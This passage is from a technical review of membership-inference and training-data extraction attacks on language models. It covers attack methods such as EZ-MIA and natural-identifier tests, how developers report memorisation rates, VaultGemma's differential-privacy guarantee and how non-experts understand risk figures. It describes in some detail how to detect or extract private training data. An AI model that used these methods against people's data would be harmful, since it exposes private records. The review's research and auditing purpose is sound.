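The team ran 18 attacks on models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The two best attacks each had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of them is among the simplest, and compares a text's probability with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Its AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest model to 0.72 on the largest, but for pretraining text it rose only from 0.57 to 0.61. Most of the rise came from curated maths problems, which the attacks detected far more easily than other text.

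Shi and colleagues also made a deliberately mismatched version of the test set, and the AUC of some attacks shifted by as much as 0.42. A shift that large can make a useless attack look impressive, so a release board can learn little from either a good or a poor result on a badly matched test set.

OLMo 2 1B first trains on 4 trillion tokens and then on a final 50 billion tokens of selected text. Banaei's team repeated this last stage from the published starting point, with the same data in the same order, but replaced a small part of it with new documents. They chose these from 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, tossing a coin to decide which document in each pair to include. The institute's own model had trained on neither document in any pair, so it shows how the model would have turned out without them.

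The main results come from 4,832 of these pairs, in which each inserted document appeared once. The team had searched the earlier training data to make sure that it shared no passage of more than 40 words with any of these documents. Attacks without a comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. When the attacker could compare the new model's probabilities with those of the institute's model, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate the attack detected only 3.8% of members. A refined version of the score detected 8.8%. No real attacker has such a perfect comparison model, but using one retrained on the same data in a different order preserved 92% of the AUC's lead over chance.

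The experiment also shows how much a false-positive rate depends on the choice of non-members. Inserting arXiv papers also raised the model's probabilities for non-member arXiv papers. The average gain for these non-members was 0.042 per token on a natural-log scale, and inserted papers gained only 0.023 more. An attacker who set a threshold using Wikipedia articles would therefore wrongly flag far too many arXiv papers. Using a separate threshold for each source raised detection at 1% false positives from 3.8% to 16.5%, and from 8.8% to 31.4% for the refined score.

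Repetition helps the attacker much more. The team inserted arXiv papers several times each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight copies.

A collection of documents is also easier to detect than a single one. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of the pairs. An attacker whose only comparison model was the published version from before the final stage would need 87 pairs. The later training that turns such a model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place. But a newspaper using this test would need matching articles that the developer could not have collected, so it would again face the missing non-member problem.

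### Why an outsider cannot prove membership

The claim by Zhang and colleagues that an author cannot prove that a developer trained a model on her article rests on four premises.

1. She must show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true, which means showing that her test has a low false-positive rate.
2. The rate that matters is the one for her own article, over all the models that the developer might have trained without it.
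3. She cannot train such models, because she knows neither the data nor the exact procedure, and could not afford the computing.
4. Measuring the rate on other texts instead does not give her the rate she needs.

If these hold, she has no way to limit the false-positive rate, and the developer can always reply that the match is a coincidence.

The second premise is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose that, by chance, half of all training runs without her article would still produce a model that predicts it very well, while the comparison texts are always hard to predict. If she flags whatever the model predicts well, the false-positive rate measured on the comparison texts is 0%, but the rate for her article is 50%. She could not discover this difference with only one finished model to examine.

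The fourth premise needs a separate defence for each kind of substitute. Articles written after the model's cutoff date differ from hers in the ways already described. Articles from the weeks before and after the cutoff are more alike, and one team found that simple classifiers could not tell such arXiv papers apart. But this helps only authors who published near the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be inaccurate, and the developer may have collected that source months earlier, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data.

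Maini's team proposed using an author's unpublished drafts as non-members. The drafts are certain not to be in the training data, but the final version tends to be more polished, so it may be easier to predict even if the model never trained on it. Publication itself can also make a text easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about the novels, but not on the novels themselves, would still predict "Harry Potter" more readily, and the test would wrongly report membership.

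The third premise is the weakest, since it depends on secrecy and cost. For OLMo 2, anyone with enough computing power can retrain a stage of the model and get a nearly perfect comparison, as Banaei's team did. A regulator with legal powers could order a developer to search its training data for the article, which would make inference unnecessary. But the premise and the argument both hold for an author facing a closed commercial model. The argument implies only that she cannot demonstrate how often attacks on such models are wrong, not that the attacks fail.

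### Random strings as known non-members

An author can bound the false positive rate on a released model if part of her text was chosen at random before the developer collected it. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After the model's release, the site takes the number from one article, draws 9,999 others at random, and ranks all 10,000 by the probability the model assigns them in that position. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top 100. In general, its chance of being in the top k of N candidates is at most k/N.

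The proof is that a model can place at most k strings in its top k, and a string that was drawn at random and did not influence the model is no more likely than the others to be among them. This requires no retraining and no knowledge of the training data. However, the string must be meaningless, because people might repeat a memorable one elsewhere on the web, as they did with Harry Potter's name. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a page's code, where only crawlers will read it.

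The watermarks they also recommend work similarly. An author uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, and later tests whether the model favours them too.

Planted strings cannot help people whose data is already in a model, and a developer can filter them out. Rossi and colleagues therefore look for random strings that are in the data anyway, which they call natural identifiers. Examples are cryptographic hashes (the long codes that software uses to label files), shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Programmers post them throughout code repositories and discussion sites, and RefinedWeb, a large web collection, contains 16,989 of them. Because the rules for generating these strings are public, an auditor can produce as many fakes as she likes. The fakes give her the non-members she lacked, ones that could just as well have been members.

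To test whether a model trained on a particular collection, the team takes 100 real identifiers from it and generates 127 fakes for each. They score all the strings with several membership-inference attacks and combine the scores. If the collection was not in the training data, the real strings should be spread evenly through the rankings. If a spread at least as uneven as the observed one would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, the team concludes that the model trained on the collection.

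The test was run on three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and on OLMo 7B. It identified every training collection and raised no false alarms in seven tests on held-out collections. If the actual false-alarm rate were 35%, seven clean results would still occur about one time in twenty, so these results are much weaker evidence of a low rate than the random generation of the fakes.

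The fake hashes need to match the format of the real ones. If the real hashes are in lower case and the fakes in upper case, the model will assign a higher probability to one style whether or not it trained on the collection, and the test will indicate membership in both cases. The result can also mislead if other websites repeat a hash, because the model may have learned it from them instead of from the collection.

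Natural identifiers can also provide the canaries for an audit of differential privacy, with no new training run. The auditor mixes each identifier from the training data with fakes, giving c candidates in all, and guesses which is real. Under pure differential privacy (for replacing one record with another), her chance of being right is at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

With 32 candidates, the limit on the rate of correct guesses is 8% for an epsilon of 1 and 64% for an epsilon of 4, compared with 3% for random guessing. Adding candidates makes the task harder, but it also makes a right guess much less likely to be luck. When Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned small Pythia models with DP-SGD on 197 identifiers, sets of 8 or 32 candidates gave higher lower bounds than pairs when epsilon was large, while smaller sets worked better when epsilon was small. They used fine-tuned models because they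 had no suitable open model with private pretraining, so the method still needs to be tested on one.

A patient cannot use any of this to find out whether her clinical note was in the training data. A note that contains no random string has no obvious set of equally likely alternatives to compare it with, and the test applies to collections rather than single notes.

### How stable is a decision about one text?

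Researchers who can train the models themselves have plenty of non-members. In *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They wanted to find out whether attacks on pretrained models do badly because the attacks are weak or because there is little to detect.

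The design starts with a pool of texts twice the size of the training set. Each of 128 reference models trains on a different random half, so every text is a member for about 64 of them and a non-member for the rest. The attacker compares the target model's score for a text with the scores from these two groups of models. The attack by Carlini and colleagues works the same way, but nobody had tried it at this scale before.

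The main tests used models trained for one pass over the data with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio commonly recommended for getting the most out of a computing budget.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat chance every time but never reached 0.7, and the larger models were not consistently more exposed. In one test on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members, so 29% of the attack's most confident guesses were wrong. Repetition again made a difference, as a 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data but 0.744 after two passes over half as much.

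These numbers come from an attacker with resources that no outsider has, so Hayes and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. Current models differ from that setting in ways that could make attacks easier or harder. They are much larger, but they also train on far more text for their size. OLMo 2 1B trains on several thousand tokens per parameter, which probably reduces the effect of any single document on the model.

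In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Krčo and colleagues estimate how vulnerable a model is to membership inference from its prediction errors on training and test data. This method could save a developer a great deal of computing, but an outsider would still lack the test data.

Hayes and colleagues then looked at individual decisions. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half a million texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data, and attacked each copy. The AUC barely varied, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007, but many individual decisions differed between copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack classified one training text as a member in about half of the copies and as a non-member in the others. The researchers call a decision indistinguishable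 from a coin flip if the attack flags the text as a member in about 41% to 59% of the copies. A large share of decisions met this criterion, more of them for members than for non-members.

A false-positive rate measured on one trained model is an average over many non-members. A report might say, "An attack with a false-positive rate of 1% flagged this woman's record." Most readers will think her record had only a 1% chance of being flagged if it was not in the data, but the chance for her record might be 0.01% or 30%.

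A flag can be informative even if it varies from one training run to another. If the attack would flag a person's record in 50% of the training runs that included it and 1% of those that did not, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50. If it would flag the record in 25% of the runs that did not include it, a flag only doubles those odds. The example that Hayes and colleagues examine in detail is probably closer to the second case, because the scores from models trained with and without the text overlap heavily. They conclude that the attack produces no reliable knowledge about membership for such texts.

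An attack's failure to flag a person's data is just as hard to interpret. If the developer retrains the model on the same data, the same attack may succeed. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limits on an attack's success already account for the randomness of training.

### Fine-tuned models and the choice of attack

Fine-tuned models leak much more and are easier to test properly. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 notes can hold out another 10,000 from the same wards and years to use as non-members.

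*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack called EZ-MIA that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The attack concentrates on positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's most likely next token is wrong. If the model was trained on the text, training will still have raised the probability of the correct token at these positions, though not enough to make it the most likely one. The comparison reveals little at the other positions because the base model was usually right there too.

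Suppose a note has three such places. Fine-tuning has raised the correct token's probability from 5% to 15% in the first and from 10% to 20% in the second, and lowered it from 4% to 3% in the third. In natural logarithms, the rises total 1.79 and the fall is 0.29. The score is the total rise divided by the total fall, about 6.2, and a high score suggests that the note was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker runs the text once through the model before fine-tuning and once through the model after it, and doesn't have to train any models.

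The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used 10,000 others as non-members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, EZ-MIA detected 66.3% of members, while SPV-MIA, the strongest earlier attack, detected 17.5%. At a rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA detected 14.0% and SPV-MIA 1.8%. The team made only three passes over the data and kept the version that did best on separate validation text, so careless training does not explain these results. On Llama-2-7B, a larger model fine-tuned on news articles, EZ-MIA detected 46.7% of members and SPV-MIA 15.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

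A developer who had tested the GPT-2 model with SPV-MIA could truthfully have reported a false-negative rate of 82.5%. With EZ-MIA, the rate is 33.7%, even though the model's weights and training data are the same. The published error rate depends on the attack as well as the model, so a release board needs to know which attack the developer ran, and when.

The false-positive rate also depends on the attacker's decision rule. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4o, and turned each text into four multiple-choice questions. The attack reached an average AUC of 0.873 without using token probabilities. It flags a text if the model answers at least two of the four questions correctly. With four options per question, a model that had never trained on the text and answered at random would reach that threshold 26% of the time, which is a very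 high false-positive rate. Requiring four correct answers would lower the rate to 0.4%, but the attack would miss more members.

The developer's fine-tuning method affects the detection rate even more than the choice of attack does. The EZ-MIA team trained three models on XSum, a set of news articles, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of members detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

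| Model | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The 1.5% figure is barely above chance, but it does not show that GPT-2 with LoRA is safe. It, too, comes from one attack on one kind of text, and Mitchell and colleagues detected their most unusual canaries perfectly in a model fine-tuned with LoRA.

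## What published reports say about memorisation

Developers of large language models seldom publish detection rates like these. If they publish any measure of leakage from the training data, it is usually a memorisation rate, the share of sampled training passages that the model reproduces when prompted with their openings. This rate is useful because a model that reproduces a private letter does more harm than one that only shows signs of having trained on it. But developers normally test only passages from the training data. Without also testing passages the model did not train on, they cannot calculate a false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the reproduced text the model would have written without having trained on it.

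### How developers measure the rate

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which Google used for its Gemma 3 family of open-weight models. Google sampled training text evenly across its sources, gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and compared the 50 tokens it generated next with the original. A passage counted as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if the edit distance (a count of insertions, deletions and substitutions) was no more than 10%. The memorisation rate is the number of matches divided by the number of continuations.

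Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, added a comparison with non-members. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, dated 2021 to 2023, and of 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the 2024 passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be the model predicting text it had not memorised. When asked for 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and at most 0.04% of the 2024 passages. The 0.04% figure comes from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

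A membership test based on recitation of 50 tokens would thus miss more than 99% of members but almost never flag a non-member. On an evenly split test set, the attack success rate would be 50.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the model recites members at least 18 times as often as non-members. The true false-positive rate may be somewhat higher, as in other tests that use newer texts as non-members.

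Leaving non-members out of an extraction test is far more misleading with some prompts. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat texts included in the prompt, and it repeated training and non-training texts equally often. They also tried a published method that searches for an unusual prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for something a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model's training. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore recommends running every extraction test on held-out text too.

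### Extraction within a number of tries

Most of these tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, and a single attempt determines whether each passage counts as memorised. But users often get randomly sampled answers, and they can ask again.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding misses a memorised passage. Pythia 12B, an open model, predicted the first 36 tokens of the continuation correctly. The correct next token ranked only second in probability, so greedy decoding took the wrong one and the output diverged from the passage from there on. With random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

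Their alternative is to ask how likely a passage is to appear at least once in n tries. Write q for the probability that one try produces the whole continuation. One try fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

An attacker needs at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) tries to have a chance p of extracting a passage, where q is the chance that a single try produces it. For the Pythia passage, 17 tries give a 95% chance. If q were one in a million, the attacker would need about three million tries for the same chance. The developer can calculate q without making these attempts, by running the model over the passage once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

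Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a user would see a memorised passage. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. With random sampling, the chance of reproducing it in one try (q) is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and it takes 580 tries to have a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once. Still, Hayes and colleagues found that greedy tests gave lower extraction rates overall than random sampling, even for modest values of n (the number of tries) and p (the required chance of at least one success). The gap grew with the size of the model and the number of copies in the training data.

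They deliberately recommend no values for n and p. A developer might tolerate easy extraction of stock phrases but not of personal details, and someone trying to extract a credit card number can check each candidate until one works. A release board's choice of n also depends on how the model is released, because a provider can limit queries through an API but not queries to downloaded weights.

### What developers have published

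*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, reproduced 1.13% of passages in the 50-token test and 3.91% in the 1,000-token test. Both figures are averages, weighted by how common each kind of text is in the training data. Meta calls these rates low and roughly on par with Llama 2's.

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate below 0.1%, less than a tenth of Llama 3's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Meta chose its passages partly by how often they occur in the training data, while Google sampled evenly across sources. An earlier report, *Gemma* (2024), shows how much the choice of text matters. On a test Google had designed for its older PaLM models, the first Gemma models seemed to memorise much less than PaLM, because the training data of the two families had little in common. A different estimate put the two families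 at about the same rate.

Google published Gemma 3's memorisation rates only as bars on a chart with a logarithmic axis, and wrote that they were much lower than for all earlier models. Counting near copies as well as exact ones raised the amount of memorised text about 24-fold. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the same increase as 14-fold for Gemini 1.5 and only 1.5-fold for the first Gemma models. For the newer models, a figure for exact copies alone would leave out most of the text that a reader would recognise as copied.

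Both reports also state that Google found no personal information in the memorised outputs. Google used an automatic detector that raises many false alarms, so it probably missed little. But the finding covers only outputs already classed as memorised, and there may have been few of them. If a test of a million passages yielded 100 memorised outputs, none with personal information, the true share of memorised outputs with personal information could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The finding also doesn't cover a phone number the model gives in an otherwise new sentence.

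The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, came closest to a proper audit. They added out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg to the training data between 1 and 128 times each, and held out a group of similar books. *Apertus* (2025) reports how much of each original 500-token continuation the model reproduced in the right order, on a scale from 0 to 1. With greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.178 on the held-out books and 0.188 on those repeated 128 times. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinarily trained 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most texts after 128 repetitions.

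Apertus's low scores are due to a training method called goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when the model learns to predict a passage. A fixed rule decides whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps, and the model tends to make mistakes at those gaps when reproducing the passage. But the rule may skip different tokens in a copy with different line breaks, which can let the model learn the whole passage. This probably explains why Apertus largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages. All 22 were from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that also occur in many versions elsewhere in its training data.

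The Apertus team also noticed a kind of false positive in which the model scored highly on tables, recipe lists and contents pages because it had learned their format. The team therefore excluded very repetitive texts from the count.

More recent releases are no more informative. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, gave it the first half of each of 965 documents from the last part of its training data and measured how closely its continuation resembled the second half. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports little resemblance on average but more for some documents, including an Estonian medical instruction text that appeared in the training data at least five times, as well as in translation.

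The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the main report on Google's current open-weight family, gives no memorisation rate. It mentions filtering the training data to remove certain personal information and reduce the risk of recitation, but gives no test of whether this worked. A regulator comparing this report with the one for Gemma 3 could not tell whether Gemma 4 memorises more or less.

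| Model | Test | Published result | Error rate, interval or guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Exact continuations of 50 and 1,000 tokens | 1.13% and 3.91% | None |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Exact and near copies of 50 tokens | Bars on a chart | None |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | The same | Bars on a chart | None |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Overlap with 500 tokens of planted books | About 0.18, whatever the number of copies | Comparison with unseen books |
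| VaultGemma (2025) | Exact and near copies of 50 tokens | None found in about a million passages | Epsilon and delta for each 1,024-token sequence |
| TildeOpen (2026) | Resemblance to the second half of a document | Low on average | Highest scores as well as averages |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | None | None | None |

Confidence intervals would be easy to add to published memorisation rates. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), outside researchers tested open models with about 1,000 prompts each and ten attempts per prompt. OLMo 3 reproduced the next 50 tokens in 1.28% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 0.67% to 1.98%. With an interval this wide, small differences between models may be due to chance.

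In the same study, Comma, another open model, reproduced the training text in 2.15% of attempts overall, but the rate varied greatly with how often a passage occurred in its training data. The rate was 0.9% for the 938 passages that occurred once and 48.5% for the 26 that occurred at least ten times. Those 26 passages accounted for more than half of all the text the model reproduced.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and its test

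VaultGemma is unusual in having both a memorisation test and a mathematical guarantee. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model from the start with DP-SGD on the same data as Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the guarantee as an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper compares the model's usefulness with that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

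With such a small delta, the guarantee limits the detection rate to about e² times the false-positive rate, and e² is about 7.4.

| False-positive rate | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.74% |
| 1% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 74% |

So an attacker who accepts wrongly flagging 1% of the sequences that were not in the training data can detect at most about 7.4% of those that were. This limit holds for any attack, and none of the memorisation rates above supports such a limit.

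The true ceiling is probably lower, but the published pair isn't enough to calculate by how much. A Gaussian trade-off curve with the same epsilon and delta would put it at about 2.3% for a false-positive rate of 1%. That figure isn't safe to quote without calculating the actual curve, because a single pair does not establish any value of mu. The rule of thumb from Gomez and colleagues doesn't apply either, since it requires a noise setting of at least 2 and VaultGemma's was about 0.61. Google already used software that can calculate the curve, so it could publish the ceilings with little extra work.

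The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text, rather than a person or a document. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

The ceiling rises quickly if a person's information occurs in several sequences, as with the hospital patient who had several notes. With two sequences the factor is e⁴ instead of e², so the ceiling at a false-positive rate of 1% is 55%. With three it is 99.75%, and someone whose phone number appears under hundreds of forum posts has almost no guaranteed protection. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) suggests that goldfish loss may have an advantage here, because it can resist memorisation of a text that occurs many times,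 although it offers no guarantee for any text.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation with the Gemma 3 procedure, using about a million passages. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. They gave no confidence limit, but if the sample was representative, zero in a million is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million. At that upper limit, 13 trillion tokens of training data would include about 390,000 memorised passages of 100 tokens each.

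Under the guarantee, training on a passage can make the model at most about 7.4 times as likely to recite it as a model trained without it, so the guarantee alone does not imply a rate of zero. If a comparable model would complete 0.04% of unseen passages by chance, VaultGemma could complete up to 0.3% of its training passages without violating the guarantee. Because the test measures how often the model recites passages, not how much training increased that likelihood, finding no recitation does not confirm that the training software worked correctly.

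An even sample of web text also consists mostly of passages that occur only once, which the differential privacy guarantee covers best. *Extracting Memorized Data from a Differentially Private Language Model* (Diwan and Alabi, 2025) instead uses passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the openings of 14,460 such passages, VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size and has no such guarantee, completed 10.7%, and the larger Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. With five random attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

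This is consistent with the guarantee, as Diwan and Alabi acknowledge, because the guarantee protects each copy separately. The result does not show that 7.6% of any private data can be extracted, because they had no comparison group of unseen passages and their published examples are standard program code that many websites share. One example is still good evidence of memorisation, because VaultGemma completed a cryptographic hash that it could hardly have produced from general knowledge of programming.

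Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page says that the company used differential privacy "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". The page gives epsilon and delta and calls the guarantee "sequence-level", but only a reader who knows that term would see that the same guarantee does not apply to text repeated across sequences.

### Presence without recitation, and the reverse

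Cooper and colleagues show how widely membership and extraction can differ. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, a novel in its training data, by calculating the probability of every 50-token continuation. They set a threshold at the highest probability in a later book by the same author, published after the training data ended, leaving out passages that book quoted from older sources. They took a probability above this threshold as evidence that the model had memorised the passage from *The Da Vinci Code*.

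By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word, meaning that 100,000 tries would produce it with a probability of 95%. A passage just above the highest threshold used for any book has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so generating it at a thousand tries a second would take several times the age of the universe. The passage still reveals that the model trained on the book, because an attacker who already has the text can measure its probability directly without generating it.

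The results varied widely between books. The figure was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and effectively zero for *Killer Instinct*, though both were in the training data. Neither figure could be predicted from the average of about 1% that Meta published for the larger model in the same family. The comparison is also limited because one later book per author cannot establish a false-positive rate the way 5,000 separate passages can.

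With greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model tended to get stuck in loops, so only 23% of the tokens it wrote after the opening of an unseen book were distinct, compared with 31% after the opening of a book it had trained on 128 times. It reproduced neither book, but an attacker might be able to use this difference as evidence of membership. The developers' low overlap score would not reveal the difference.

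A model may recite a passage without disclosing anything private. When Apertus recites the Bible, it could have learned the text from any of countless copies, so the recitation does not show that one particular website was in the training data. Diwan and Alabi sent VaultGemma 200 requests for people's contact details, and two answers matched real people. They confirmed the matches by finding the details on the public web, and state that the result is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. One of the two people had a page on a local council's website. Someone whose contact details are already public may still object to a chatbot giving them out, but the model has not disclosed a secret.

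The relevant measurement depends on what the attacker already has. The insurer in the earlier example holds a customer's blood test and wants to know whether it was in a cancer dataset, so it needs membership inference, not extraction. A blackmailer who wants to read a private letter needs extraction. A memorisation rate of zero would give the letter's author some reassurance, but the former cancer patient would learn almost nothing from it about their own risk.

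### One curve for several attacks

As mentioned earlier, the trade-off curve of a differentially private model also limits attempts to guess an attribute or reconstruct a record. Kulynych and colleagues proved the general formula in their 2025 paper. Write f(x) for the false-negative rate on the curve at a false-positive rate of x. Then

chance of success with the model ≤ 1 − f(chance of success without it).

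The attacker's chance before seeing the model, the baseline, simply takes the place of the false-positive rate.

Suppose an attacker uses a fixed rule to guess, from a finished model, which of ten equally likely diagnoses a patient's record contains. If the model was trained without her record, he is right 10% of the time, whatever his rule. Each possible guess, such as "asthma", acts as a flag for a record with that diagnosis. For a model trained without her record, the ten flags' false-positive rates add up to 100%, so they average 10%. For a model trained on her record with asthma in it, the curve limits how often the rule guesses asthma, and the same holds for the other nine diagnoses. His chance of being right is therefore at most the average of the ten limits. Each extra percentage point of false positives raises the limit by less than the one before, so that average cannot exceed the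 limit at a 10% false-positive rate.

Applied to VaultGemma's published epsilon and delta, the result gives the following ceilings for a detail that occurs in only one training sequence.

| Attacker's chance without the model | Highest possible chance with it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.074% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 74% |
| 1 in 2 | 93% |

A long secret is much better protected than one with only two possible answers. The chance of guessing a random 16-digit number is one in ten million billion. That chance is still negligible when multiplied by 7.4, so the ceiling on the chance of a correct guess comes almost entirely from delta and is about one in nine billion.

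The result requires a proven trade-off curve for the training procedure. An epsilon-delta pair also gives a valid limit, as in the table, but usually a much looser one. The limit applies to the same privacy unit as the guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues note that a guarantee for single documents therefore limits the risk to a document, not to an individual. Whoever calculates the limit must also choose a realistic baseline.

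The formula needs a curve that nobody has for a model trained without differential privacy. Ordinary training involves some randomness, but no proof limits how much one record can change the finished model, so the only upper limit anyone can state is 100%. Membership-inference attack results cannot supply this curve, because a better attack may detect far more members, as happened with the fine-tuned GPT-2 model described earlier.

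## What non-experts understand

No published study seems to have shown lay readers or officials the results of a membership-inference attack and then checked what they concluded. In the closest one, the interview study *Comprehension from Chaos* (2022), researchers told participants that a company could learn which records in a result were theirs. Participants explained how acceptable they found this in several cases, including records of dating app members, frequent drug users and people with a particular health condition. The researchers described the attack as certain to succeed, so the answers don't show how people would judge an attack that makes mistakes.

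Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on explaining differential privacy, and from older research on medical tests and statistical significance.

### Two chances out of 100

In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues surveyed 963 US adults. Each respondent imagined that their employer was asking staff whether their manager supported them adequately. In this scenario, the respondent wants to answer "no", but all their colleagues will answer "yes". The manager knows this and may retaliate. To protect the respondent, the company adds random noise to the number of "no" answers before reporting it to the manager.

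The researchers explained the strength of this protection in three ways. A text version told respondents how many of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered "no" if they did not take part, and how many if they did. A second version added icon arrays, grids of 100 small pictures with the relevant number coloured in. The third showed five sample reports for each choice, without probabilities. Each respondent saw one explanation, at one of four values of epsilon.

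| Epsilon | Reports out of 100 that point to a "no" if the respondent stays out | If the respondent takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

These two numbers describe error rates in everyday language. The manager is guessing whether one person's answer is in the data. The first number is his false-positive rate, and the second is his detection rate.

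One control group read that there was no privacy protection, so the manager would know the answer for certain. The other read a general description of differential privacy that did not mention epsilon.

To measure comprehension, the researchers asked whether the manager was more likely to believe that the respondent had answered "no" if they really had than if they had not, and whether he was more than twice as likely to believe it. They also asked whether respondents felt they understood the protection, had enough information to decide and were confident in deciding, and whether they would share their answer. The table gives the main effects as odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a ratio of 2 means that an explanation doubled the odds.

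| Outcome | Comparison group | Text | Text and icons | Sample reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More correct answers about the risk | Sample reports | 4.68 (3.35–6.54) | 7.56 (5.30–10.77) | – |
| More correct answers about the risk | No privacy protection | No clear effect | 2.36 (1.38–4.05) | 0.32 (0.19–0.54) |
| Feeling of understanding the protection | Description without epsilon | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
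| Feeling of having enough information | Description without epsilon | 1.76 (1.07–2.88) | 1.66 (1.02–2.72) | No clear effect |
| Confidence in deciding | Description without epsilon | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Willingness to share | Description without epsilon | Over 2 (1.41–4.3) | Nearly 2 (1.12–3.37) | Nearly 4 (2.14–6.57) |

Showing the two chances out of 100 clearly helped people answer questions about the risk, especially with icons, but it did not make them feel they understood the protection any better. Respondents were less willing to share data as epsilon rose, so they were using the information. But the group that saw sample reports understood the risk least and was the most willing to share, so a company that chose its explanation by participation rate would have picked the worst one.

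The scenario was much simpler than one involving a language model. It involved one noisy count, a known observer and an obvious harm, and respondents only had to imagine it. The sample was younger and better educated than the US population, and respondents who were good with numbers did better.

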